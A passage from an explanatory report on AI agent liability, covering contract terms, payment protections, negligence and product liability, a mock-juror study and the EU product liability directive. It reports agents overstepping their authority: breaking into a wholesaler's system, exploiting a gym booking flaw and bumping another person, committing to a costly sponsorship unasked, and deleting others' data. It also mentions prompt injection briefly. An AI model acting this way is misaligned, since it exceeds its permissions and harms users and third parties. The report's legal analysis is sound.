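Without an indemnity, the firm expects to pay $10,000 a year for harm if it skips the precaution and $2,500 if it takes it. The precaution saves $7,500 but costs $9,000, so the firm skips it. If the developer instead agrees to cover the remaining risk for firms that take the precaution, and includes the price of this cover in every customer's subscription, taking the precaution cuts the firm's expected payment from $10,000 to zero. That saving exceeds the $9,000 cost, so the firm takes the precaution. A negligence rule creates the same drop in liability when a careless party owes for all the harm, but a contract defines the required precaution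 in advance, so no judge has to decide what was reasonable.

The condition works because the customer has something to lose. Customers who are merely told to be careful have much less reason to comply. OpenAI requires users to supervise their agents, but users are responsible for their agents' actions whether or not they supervise them. Splunk requires customers who run its AppDynamics monitoring software on their own machines to keep backups and install updates. Those precautions are sensible, and a similar clause for agents would have suited PocketOS. But unless a customer who breaks the clause loses some protection, the clause adds little to the loss the customer already faced.

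Covering intrusions would cost the developer $2,500 a year for this firm, about a fifth of the $12,000 it receives in fees. The cost would be twice as much for a firm whose victims always claimed. The developer would also need to know whether the customer had met its obligations. It can check whether its own filter was on, but it can't easily check whether a manager read the login request before approving it. A dispute over whether someone "ignored" a safety feature could take longer to settle than the original claim.

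The exclusions matter just as much. OpenAI doesn't cover infringement when the customer combined the output with products or services from elsewhere, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion. An agent is useful largely because it connects to other companies' systems, so an indemnity for its actions would rarely pay out if it had that exclusion. Docker excludes anything an AI agent does from the only indemnity it gives. For now, a customer that wants cover for an agent's actions may be more likely to get it from an insurer-backed guarantee.

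Contracts can also make customers liable for bypassing a safeguard. In May 2025, OpenAI forbade business customers from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. A customer that did so had to cover any resulting third-party claims, without a cap, and could also owe OpenAI for indirect losses that it would not otherwise have had to pay. Such terms probably protect built-in safeguards better than optional ones, because using an "off" switch that the developer provides is hardly a bypass.

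Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking its policies or that the service is at risk, without owing anything for the consequences, including lost data. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself do damage, for instance by leaving a database half moved. Because Anthropic doesn't have to pay for that damage, it is readier to act in an emergency, and perhaps a little too ready when it has misread the situation.

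### What a large customer can negotiate

Customers who spend enough can negotiate the standard terms. Anthropic allows changes that both sides sign, and Docker lets an order form override its general terms if the form expressly provides for that and both companies authorise it. A chain with 3,000 hotels might be able to negotiate such changes, but a hotel with one purchasing agent is unlikely to get the chance.

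Such a customer would naturally start with the cap, but doubling it to 24 months' fees would raise the developer's saving from the approval step by only $180, to $360. A customer that wants to change how the developer behaves should tie the cap to the possible loss instead of the fees. It could accept the ordinary cap for wasted orders and ask for a much higher one for intrusions and deleted data. It would also need to remove the exclusion for lost data, because otherwise the contract wouldn't cover that loss, however high the cap.

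Audit rights affect whether anybody can prove a claim. Docker's standard agreement lets the vendor inspect the customer's records on ten days' notice to check that the customer is paying for everything it uses. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to give business customers an independent auditor's report on its security controls once a year, on request. A customer could not use either provision to find out why an agent had searched for a password. The customer would need the right to see the logs, the settings and any recent changes to the model, a kind of access that British bank customers did not have in the 1990s. The vendor would also need a duty to keep those records long enough for the customer to use them.

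A bigger change is to buy the agent's work instead of the software, as companies do when they outsource payroll. The hotel chain would pay per correct order, and the software firm would promise, say, that at most one order in 200 would be wrong and refund the cost of any errors beyond that. The firm that configures the agent would then pay for the agent's mistakes, so it would choose to run a $10 check that prevented $50 of bad orders. It might also refuse to let the hotels change the spending limits, since it would pay for any resulting errors.

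Like the chip card rule, performance promises tend to secure only what they specify. A firm paid for correct orders will concentrate on getting orders right. An agent that broke into a wholesaler's system to find scarce towels might even improve the firm's score until someone discovered the break-in. The contract would need a separate promise about where the agent may log in, with a separate financial penalty for breaking it.

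### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Most people are likely to encounter this problem when shopping. Suppose a woman asks her agent for a coffee grinder costing about $60, and it buys a $900 espresso machine with her debit card. OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions an agent carries out on their behalf, and tells them to raise errors promptly with their bank or payment provider. If the shop won't take the machine back, she needs to know whether the law treats the payment as unauthorised.

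In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. Under the rule's official commentary, a customer who gives a card to someone, such as a relative or colleague, who then spends more than she allowed is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make payments.

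The wording on unauthorised payments was plainly written for people, and an AI agent isn't a person, but that may not matter. If the agent is treated like a colleague who borrowed the customer's card, it exceeded its authority and the customer pays. If it is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit judges thought when they considered Perplexity's shopping agent under the federal hacking law, the customer made the payment herself. Either way, she would struggle to argue that the espresso machine purchase was unauthorised.

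A credit card customer can owe at most $50 for unauthorised use, but the definition of that term is less favourable to her. It excludes use by anyone with apparent authority, meaning someone the customer has led others to believe may use the card. A customer who stores her card number in a shopping agent has arguably given it that authority. She can still dispute a charge for other reasons, such as goods that never arrived. Under British and EU law, the test is whether the payer consented to the payment, which leads to much the same argument about what she agreed to when she set up the agent.

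Her position is better if a criminal was involved. If a thief stole her card details from the agent and used them elsewhere, the payments look like ordinary fraud. Her case is harder if a criminal hid instructions on a web page that led the agent to make a payment (prompt injection). She never agreed to that payment, but the bank may argue that she accepted the risk when she gave the agent her card. She may reply that she did not authorise a payment that a criminal obtained by deception.

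Banks' terms can't take away the protection American consumers have by law. But banks can try to define in advance what counts as authorised, as Wells Fargo has by treating an agent's instructions as the customer's own. OpenAI sends the customer to her bank, which may send her back to the agent she chose. ConductAtlas finds that the terms of AI providers, payment networks and card issuers don't clearly allocate the loss from unwanted purchases. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its liability to a merchant at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify it.

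A customer who expects to pay for the espresso machine can set simple limits on the agent's spending. She can give it a prepaid card with $100 on it, or set her bank's app to require her approval for anything larger. When she wants the agent to stop, she should tell the bank as well as the agent. If the rule for borrowed cards applies, payments after that notice are unauthorised, and the loss from them moves back to the bank.

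## Who pays under existing negligence and product liability law

A victim who never signed a contract, such as the hotel that lost its towels to another hotel's agent, has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongful harm outside contracts. The victim usually has to prove either negligence or product liability.

### What a negligence claim requires

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide blame for harm involving AI. They list much the same requirements in American law as Whittaker does in English law: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a foreseeable harm caused by the breach. The victim must also have suffered a loss that the law compensates.

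A claim can fail before anyone looks at the agent, because the victim must have suffered a loss that the law compensates. American, English and Australian courts are all reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as the extra cost of buying towels elsewhere at short notice. They are much readier to award them for injury or property damage. Many agent mistakes lose people only money or time, so some victims will have no claim however careless the defendant was.

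If the hotel gets past this obstacle, what it has to prove depends on whom it sues.

| Defendant | Possible carelessness | Where proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| User (the other hotel's manager) | Giving the agent too much access, or approving a dangerous request | Few managers would expect an order for towels to end in a break-in |
| Deployer (the software firm) | Leaving out a login limit, or failing to monitor the agent | The limit might not have stopped this intrusion |
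| Developer | Poor training, testing or safeguards | Better training might not have changed this one action |

An agent's unpredictability makes it hard to show that the harm was foreseeable. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a developer can't predict which mistake a model will make, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will choose. Anat Lior has proposed that courts ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. A developer may not foresee a break-in at a particular wholesaler, but it can foresee that some agents will pursue their tasks in harmful ways. Yao accepts that this approach helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't tell a court how to divide the blame. Developers will also find it harder to argue that such harm was unforeseeable now that the break-ins of 2026 have been publicized.

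The opacity of AI systems makes it hard for victims to prove breach and causation. Herbosch notes that a harmful error may come from substandard development or from the imperfections that remain in a very good system. If a model goes badly wrong once in 10,000 tasks, it will eventually hurt somebody even if the developer took all the care a court could require. The developer has the test results and the expertise to interpret them, which the victim usually lacks. The European Union considered letting courts presume causation once a victim had shown fault and harm, but did not adopt the proposal.

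Even when a missing gate is obvious, the victim has to show that it would probably have worked. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so a software firm that left out an approval step might owe nothing. A firm that carelessly left out an automated check, which blocked most of the same commands, would be more likely to lose. This rule gives firms more reason to add gates that demonstrably stop harm than to add approve buttons. (The other hotel's manager could still testify that he would have refused such an odd request, and a jury might believe him.)

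### Why most agent errors count as design defects

Product liability could avoid some of these problems, at least in theory. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its intended design, such as a toaster with a loose wire. The manufacturer pays for the resulting harm even if it was careful. A design defect is present in every unit, and liability depends on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn buyers about a danger.

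According to Herbosch, most harmful outputs from agents result from how the model was trained, so courts usually treat them as design defects rather than manufacturing defects such as a loose wire. If an agent searches for another password after a failed login, every copy of its model probably has the same tendency.

American courts once applied strict liability to design defects too. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this changed with a 1998 guide for judges from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. The guide recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to negligence, so the victim has to argue about that tradeoff.

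Anthropic's automated check illustrates how such an argument might go. Using only its fast first stage would catch more unwanted actions but also block far more ordinary ones. A victim could call that a safer design, and Anthropic could reply that it would interrupt too much useful work. A jury would then have to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one accident, and engineers disagree about that.

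Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring part of this dispute back under strict liability. A developer would pay for harm its agent caused because of flawed or biased data, even if the developer had been careful. The rest of the law would need only modest changes.

The proposal gives developers a stronger reason to improve their data, but victims would still have to trace a particular mistake to that data, which only the developer could easily do. A developer might also escape strict liability by showing that its data was sound and the error came from somewhere else in training. Without access to the developer's records, a victim could find this rule almost as hard to use as negligence.

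Warnings work best for a danger that a buyer can understand and avoid, such as an agent that uses every permission it receives. They don't help outsiders who never see them, such as the hotel that lost its towels.

A victim may first have to persuade the court that an agent is a product. Ball describes a "liability wall" around American software, made up of contractual disclaimers, the difficulty of linking intangible code to physical harm, and uncertainty about what a careful programmer would do. This protection has begun to weaken. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over iPhone battery software. After a car crash, a federal appeals court let a design claim proceed against Snap over a camera filter that displayed the user's speed.

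### Whether an agent is like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Applied to AI, this rule would make a deployer pay whenever its agent did something that would have been careless in a human employee. The victim wouldn't need to prove anything about the model's training or the deployer's own conduct.

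Nguyen and colleagues describe a policy argument for this rule. If a company is liable for harm caused by a purchasing clerk but not for harm caused by an AI agent doing the same job, it has an extra reason to replace the clerk. Vicarious liability can also greatly affect what a company owes. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant pay for the entire harm.

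Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because it makes one party liable for another's wrong, and an agent isn't a person who can commit one. A court could still judge the agent by what a careful clerk would have done, but clerks don't try thousands of passwords in a minute or misread a column the way a model does. An employer isn't liable for harm done on a "frolic", the legal term for when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own. An agent that breaks into a wholesaler's system to get towels is still pursuing its assigned task, so a deployer might struggle to use this defence, but an agent that published insults about the wholesaler would be harder to classify.

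Courts can often hold a company responsible without settling any of this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument, as the Australian law firm Astris Law notes. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

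The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning also suits a business whose AI agent deals with customers, because it depends on what the business told people, not on how the software works. A bill for C$812 won't change an airline's behaviour by itself, but regulators can seek larger penalties. Australia's Federal Court ordered the hotel-booking site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties under consumer law, for conduct that included the way its algorithm ranked hotels.

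In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor of recruitment software, alleging that the software's screening discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and was rejected every time. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could still be directly liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates.

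In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for Mobley to pursue the age claims on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling awarded money or decided whether the software discriminated. The case rests on discrimination statutes, under which some claims need no proof of intent or carelessness, so it doesn't settle what a vendor owes under negligence law. But it suggests that a vendor whose software makes its customers' decisions may share their legal duties. A vendor could try to avoid this by leaving the final rejection to a person, though that would change little if the recruiter rejected everyone the software marked down.

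### When the agent chooses the method

Yao thinks existing doctrines can handle agents if courts look closely at the step that caused the harm. If the user controlled each step and the AI served as a tool, ordinary product law applies. If the agent began pursuing a goal nobody gave it, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a frolic. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for building an agent that could depart from its task without checking back.

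Most agent work falls under what Yao calls collaborative planning, in which the user often sets the goal and the agent chooses the method. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Heyneman never approved the sponsorship, so responsibility might fall on whoever supplied the agent without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

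In some collaborations, the AI instead makes recommendations that a person carries out. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold professionals to a duty to check such advice, but would let some of the blame fall on a developer whose product presented guesses as facts.

The analogies are incomplete because a contractor who uses dangerous methods or an employee on a frolic can be sued, but an AI agent can't. Yao therefore has to assign the agent's liability to someone else, usually the developer or deployer. That may well be good policy, but the comparison with contractors doesn't establish it. Strict liability for drift would also require American courts to depart from their current approach to design defects.

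Yao's contractor rule could discourage users from adding gates, because a user who says "get me into Davos" and goes to bed has a better defence than one who chooses the contacts and edits the messages. Yao partly addresses this by letting courts blame users who knowingly grant unlimited authority to make contracts or who switch the agent to an autonomous mode after a specific warning. Even so, the more cautious user may still have the weaker defence in some cases.

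Courts need a detailed record of instructions, tool calls and approvals to apply these distinctions. Yao therefore proposes that they treat missing or selective logs as evidence against whoever controlled the logging.

### The gym booking

Existing negligence and product liability law may do little for someone with a small loss, as the Australian fitness-class case shows. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw for a place in a popular morning class. OpenClaw is software that people install to run their own agents, and his ran on Claude. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the system was meant to allow. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

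Axios says that the agent bumped someone who had a confirmed place in the class. That is worse than losing a position on the waiting list, since a person on the list might never have got in. If the class costs A$30 and half the people on the list usually get a place, a customer who loses a position on the list has lost something worth about A$15, plus some annoyance.

The customer's simplest option would be to complain to the gym, because they have a contract with it and can ask for a refund or a place in another class without knowing anything about AI. The cost would then fall on the gym, which had no control over the agent but could have had the flaw in its booking system repaired. The gym could in turn complain to whoever supplied the system. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, says many small businesses have the same security gap.

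A claim against Andrew would be harder. He was both user and deployer, since he chose the software and connected it to the booking site. The customer would have to show that he was careless in letting the agent change other people's bookings without a check. He could answer that he had made an ordinary request and hardly anyone expected a gym booking to involve hacking. Someone who did the same thing after reading about his case would have a weaker excuse. A court might also expect more of a person who works in AI.

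By December 2025 the Australian government planned to rely on existing legislation and regulators rather than a special AI law, according to the law firm Thomson Geer. Another firm, Mallesons, expects organisations to be liable for their agents in many cases, and lists consumer, contract and privacy law alongside negligence. Consumer law mainly governs conduct in trade or commerce, though, so it may not cover Andrew, who was only trying to get some exercise.

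The customer could also sue the makers of OpenClaw for leaving out a confirmation step, or Anthropic for training a model that exploited the flaw. Either claim would need expert evidence that a different design would have prevented the removal, and one hour of an expert's time would cost more than the customer lost. A missed class is also not an injury or property damage, the main losses that product liability covers.

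Under Yao's questions, liability depends on why the agent removed the other person. If it did so to get Andrew a place, it chose a harmful method for an authorised goal, and liability should fall on the developer or deployer, which is awkward because Andrew was the deployer. If it had already booked his place and removed the other person for no useful reason, that looks more like drift, and the developer would be strictly liable. The logs might settle the matter, but Andrew probably controls them because OpenClaw runs on its users' own systems.

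Now suppose the agent had removed a patient from a hospital's waiting list, and the delay left the patient disabled. The serious injury would mean large damages, and lawyers would be willing to take the case, even though the agent's conduct and the missing limit would be the same. Andrew would have faced almost no legal pressure to add that limit until the harm was severe.

### How courts divide the bill

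When several parties are at fault, an American jury usually assigns each a percentage of the blame. Under comparative fault, the victim's own percentage reduces the award, so someone who is 10% responsible for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. A few states, including Maryland, still follow contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Many others bar recovery once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. A business like PocketOS, whose own mistakes contributed to its loss, could therefore recover only part of it or nothing.

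States also differ on what happens when one defendant can't pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, and the victim bears any shortfall. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant who is at fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a wealthy defendant is 1% to blame for a $100,000 loss, a poor defendant is 98% to blame, and the victim is 1% to blame. The wealthy defendant could have to pay $99,000. It can try to recover the poor defendant's share, but will get little if that defendant has no money. Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose fault passes a threshold, often 51%.

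Whether a software firm adds an approval step can depend on whether liability is proportionate or joint and several. Suppose again that the step costs $9,000, and that there is a 2% yearly chance of a $1,000,000 intrusion, for an expected loss of $20,000 a year. A jury would put 30% of the blame on the firm for leaving the step out and 70% on the hotel that used the agent, but would clear the firm if it had added the step. Under proportionate liability, leaving the step out costs the firm 30% of the expected loss, or $6,000 a year, so the firm doesn't add it. Under joint and several liability, the firm must also cover the hotel's share if the hotel has no money. Leaving the step out then costs the firm $20,000 a year, so it adds the step. If the hotel can pay its share, the firm's cost falls back to $6,000. Joint and several liability therefore encourages a solvent firm to restrict agents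 used by customers who couldn't pay for the damage.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share of blame

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment on how jurors might set these percentages. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and each judged two of four invented cases. In each case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and the company that developed and deployed the AI. The cases involved a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, deleted business data, and an AI that leaked an unpublished novel.

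The deletion case is the closest to everyday agent work. A restaurant owner asked the AI to fix his slow website, without mentioning that his neighbour's electronics shop kept its data on the same server. The AI needed space, assumed older records were useless and deleted them without asking. Most belonged to the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending free backups.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some blame in at least one case. One participant put 65% of the blame on the AI in the deletion case because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again among the other three.

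When the AI was removed, at least part of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user rather than the company in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed it. This is partly arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, 27% of answers still moved extra blame onto the victim or user. One participant initially assigned 40% of the blame to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. Without the AI, the user's share rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%, while the company's fell to 30%.

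These results suggest that a company won't always pay for all the harm its agent causes, even when a simple confirmation step would have prevented it. In the deletion case, the shop owner received 41.2% of the blame on average, which would leave him about $58,800 to recover. A third of one group put his share between 50% and 70%, enough to leave him with nothing in a state with a 50% bar. In another group, about half put the company's share between 25% and 50%. A company that expects to pay that share gains from adding a confirmation step only if the step prevents harm worth more than two to four times its cost.

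In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how their percentages would affect what each party paid. Few changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold. Among people who had learned about one of these thresholds, 10 of 258 answers did so, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the threshold at which it became liable for the whole award, and justified the change by assuming something about the company that the case didn't mention.

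Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. This rule would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim. The participants answered online, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. Nguyen and colleagues also treated the developer and deployer as a single company, reasoning that such firms can divide the cost by contract.

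### How strong a reason to gate

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it where their choices contributed to the harm. That would put the most pressure on developers, who can change a model's tendencies, and less on deployers, who set most of the limits on what an agent can reach.

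Firms can tell more easily what negligence law requires of them once people agree on what careful firms do. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects outsiders, costs a significant amount or has legal consequences. Developers would also have to keep secure logs, show how certain an agent is of its advice, and have it check periodically that it is still doing what the user wanted. A judge could verify that these features exist without understanding the model. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmations and stop reading them. A court that checked only for a confirmation step could therefore reward firms for a safeguard that rarely works.

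Until such a standard is settled, the legal pressure on deployers is uneven. A deployer whose agent talks to customers should expect to be held liable for what the agent tells them, and cheap precautions are worth taking. The law gives deployers less reason to take expensive precautions, because so many victims suffer losses it doesn't compensate, can't prove causation or never sue.

Ball objects to leaving these decisions to courts. Judges, juries and scholars built America's strict product liability largely without legislation, and they could extend it to AI in the same way. Ball compares the results to a casino, in which a few claimants win huge sums. One proposed alternative would protect firms from lawsuits if they follow agreed industry practices. Under another, AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The contract would provide generous cover for a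 florist and less for a hospital, in return for protection from tort claims.

Such contracts could make cover conditional on particular gates, as OpenAI does with its copyright filters. Their weakness, as one of Ball's readers pointed out, is that people without a contract can't negotiate the terms. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for third parties and let lawmakers set minimum terms. The hotel that lost its towels would then depend on terms agreed by two companies that both save money if it recovers less.

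Lawsuits are also slow compared with changes in AI agents. Mobley sued in 2023, and more than two years later the court still hadn't decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from asking the user to using an automated check within a year. If a firm leaves out an approval step in 2026 and is sued over it, the verdict may come after most firms have stopped relying on approval steps, although the damages could still make them more careful about whatever they use next.

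## Statutes and bills that reassign liability

Legislatures can change who pays for an agent's mistakes without waiting years for court decisions to accumulate. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, says they can hold companies liable for carelessness (the stick), give immunity to companies that adopt safeguards (the carrot), or compensate victims from a fund regardless of fault (the net). Most American proposals use the stick or the carrot. The European Union has gone further than liability for carelessness by extending strict liability for defective products to software.

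### Europe makes software a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Manufacturers remain strictly liable for defects, and software now counts as a product whether customers download it or use it on the supplier's computers. Victims in Europe therefore won't first have to argue that an AI agent is a product, as victims in America may.

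The developer of a model counts as a manufacturer, and so does a firm that builds the model into an agent or only puts its own name on somebody else's agent. Businesses that resell agents under their own brand will therefore be liable for injuries even if they did nothing wrong, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A hotel that rents a model and builds an agent for its own use could count as a manufacturer too. If a defective model makes the whole agent defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the developer or the firm that built the agent. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable as well, which matters because most of the best-known developers are American.

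Even under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable only if its agent is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. An agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks might not be defective, and courts will have to decide what failure rate is too high. In hard cases, the argument over defectiveness may look a lot like the American one about design defects.

The directive still rules out several of the usual excuses. Courts must consider the foreseeable use of a product, including users' lapses of concentration. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so a developer could hardly call an inattentive click unforeseeable. A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing its dangers. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, whereas Docker's terms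 leave such harm to the customer. The European rules favour safeguards that work when nobody is paying attention, such as running an automated check or denying the agent a tool.

### Liability that lasts as long as control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. Software makers can't use this defence while they still control the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. They are liable if an update makes the product dangerous or if they fail to supply an update it needs to stay safe. If a developer updates its model in March and the agent starts searching for passwords after failed logins, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the January version didn't do this.

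This suits hosted models, over which developers keep most control. It fits models with openly released weights less well, because the developer can't install updates on users' computers, and a manufacturer isn't liable when an owner neglects a safety update. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then sells it becomes a manufacturer itself.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the volunteers who wrote it aren't. A large developer that releases model weights to attract paying customers would have trouble claiming the exemption. It might still reduce its liability for later defects by giving up control of the model, but the public would then lose the protection of the developer's monitoring and ability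 to shut the model down.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. It isn't enough that the company didn't know about it. Member states may narrow or exclude this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith.

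### Making companies open their records

British bank customers in the 1990s couldn't show that a bank's computer was wrong because the bank had the records. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court can order the company to present it in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

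The court makes the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Those requirements include any legal duty to equip the product to keep logs. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if such a defect typically causes harm of that kind.

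Disclosure won't help much if nobody can interpret the records. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm. The European Parliament and Council give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain them. The company can contest every presumption, but it will need good records of its own to do so. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with a directive meant to be uniform.

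These rules raise the probability that a company has to pay (q in the gating inequality). They also give the company a reason to log what its agents do, although a log doesn't stop an agent from acting.

### Most agent losses fall outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive doesn't cover property used only for work, or any data used for work. The table applies these limits to several harms, assuming in each case that the agent was defective and caused the loss.

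| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An agent takes over another hotel's towel delivery | No, because the victim is a company and its loss is financial |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database | No, because the data belongs to a business |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses the data for work |
| An agent deletes somebody's family photos | Yes, but there may be no loss to compensate if a backup exists |
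| A shopper's agent buys a $900 espresso machine | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent rejects a job applicant because of her age | No, because discrimination alone doesn't qualify |
| A hospital's agent drops a patient from a waiting list, and the delay leaves her disabled | Yes |

Victims may still have claims under other laws, such as negligence or discrimination law. But the directive doesn't cover the most common losses from today's agents, which are money, time and business data. So it gives the maker of the hotel's purchasing agent no additional reason to prevent a break-in that costs other hotels $1,000,000.

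The new rules do more for consumers with modest losses because they end a €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Someone whose agent ruined a €300 appliance could now claim, although few people will go to court over that amount.

### What contracts can still change

A company can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, and a member state can't cap that liability by law. Suppose the purchasing agent orders food for a care home, and a dangerous substitution is as likely and as costly as the intrusion in the earlier examples. Under a typical cap, the $9,000 approval step would save the developer only $180 a year. If there were no cap and residents could claim all their losses from the developer, the step could save it $15,000 a year, provided a court would find the agent defective.

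Companies can still reallocate the loss among themselves. Whoever compensates the residents can seek reimbursement from the other manufacturers under national law, and Reed Smith advises clients to review their indemnities. An indemnity from the software firm would again give that firm more reason to add the step and the developer less reason to retrain the model. The developer would still have some reason to retrain it, because it must pay the residents if the software firm goes bankrupt.

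Under the directive, a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a vulnerability made the product defective. This should encourage companies to protect agents against instructions hidden in web pages, at least where those instructions could lead to injury, property damage or the loss of someone's personal files. But the victim's carelessness can reduce the award, for instance if the victim didn't install an update that would have prevented the harm.

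### An uneven start across Europe

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the start date as "after 9 December 2026", but a later correction moved it by a day, so the rules cover products that companies put on the market from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but software that is substantially modified from that day counts as a new product. An update is a substantial modification if it changes what the product does in a way the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Developers update their agents often, so some older agents may soon come under the new rules.

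An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps but had not published a draft, and Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that makers of apps and AI systems will be liable from 9 December and that consumers will be able to claim for lost data. In Austria, a consultation on the draft law ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

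The delay matters because a victim generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until the country has put it into national law. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but that may not be enough for them to treat software as a product. For now, a company's liability for the same agent could depend on the country in which it harms someone.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims by businesses such as the hotel that lost its towels. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a centre-right member who led the work on simplifying the AI Act said Europe already had enough, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*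 (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member wanted a new law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several companies.

### California and Colorado

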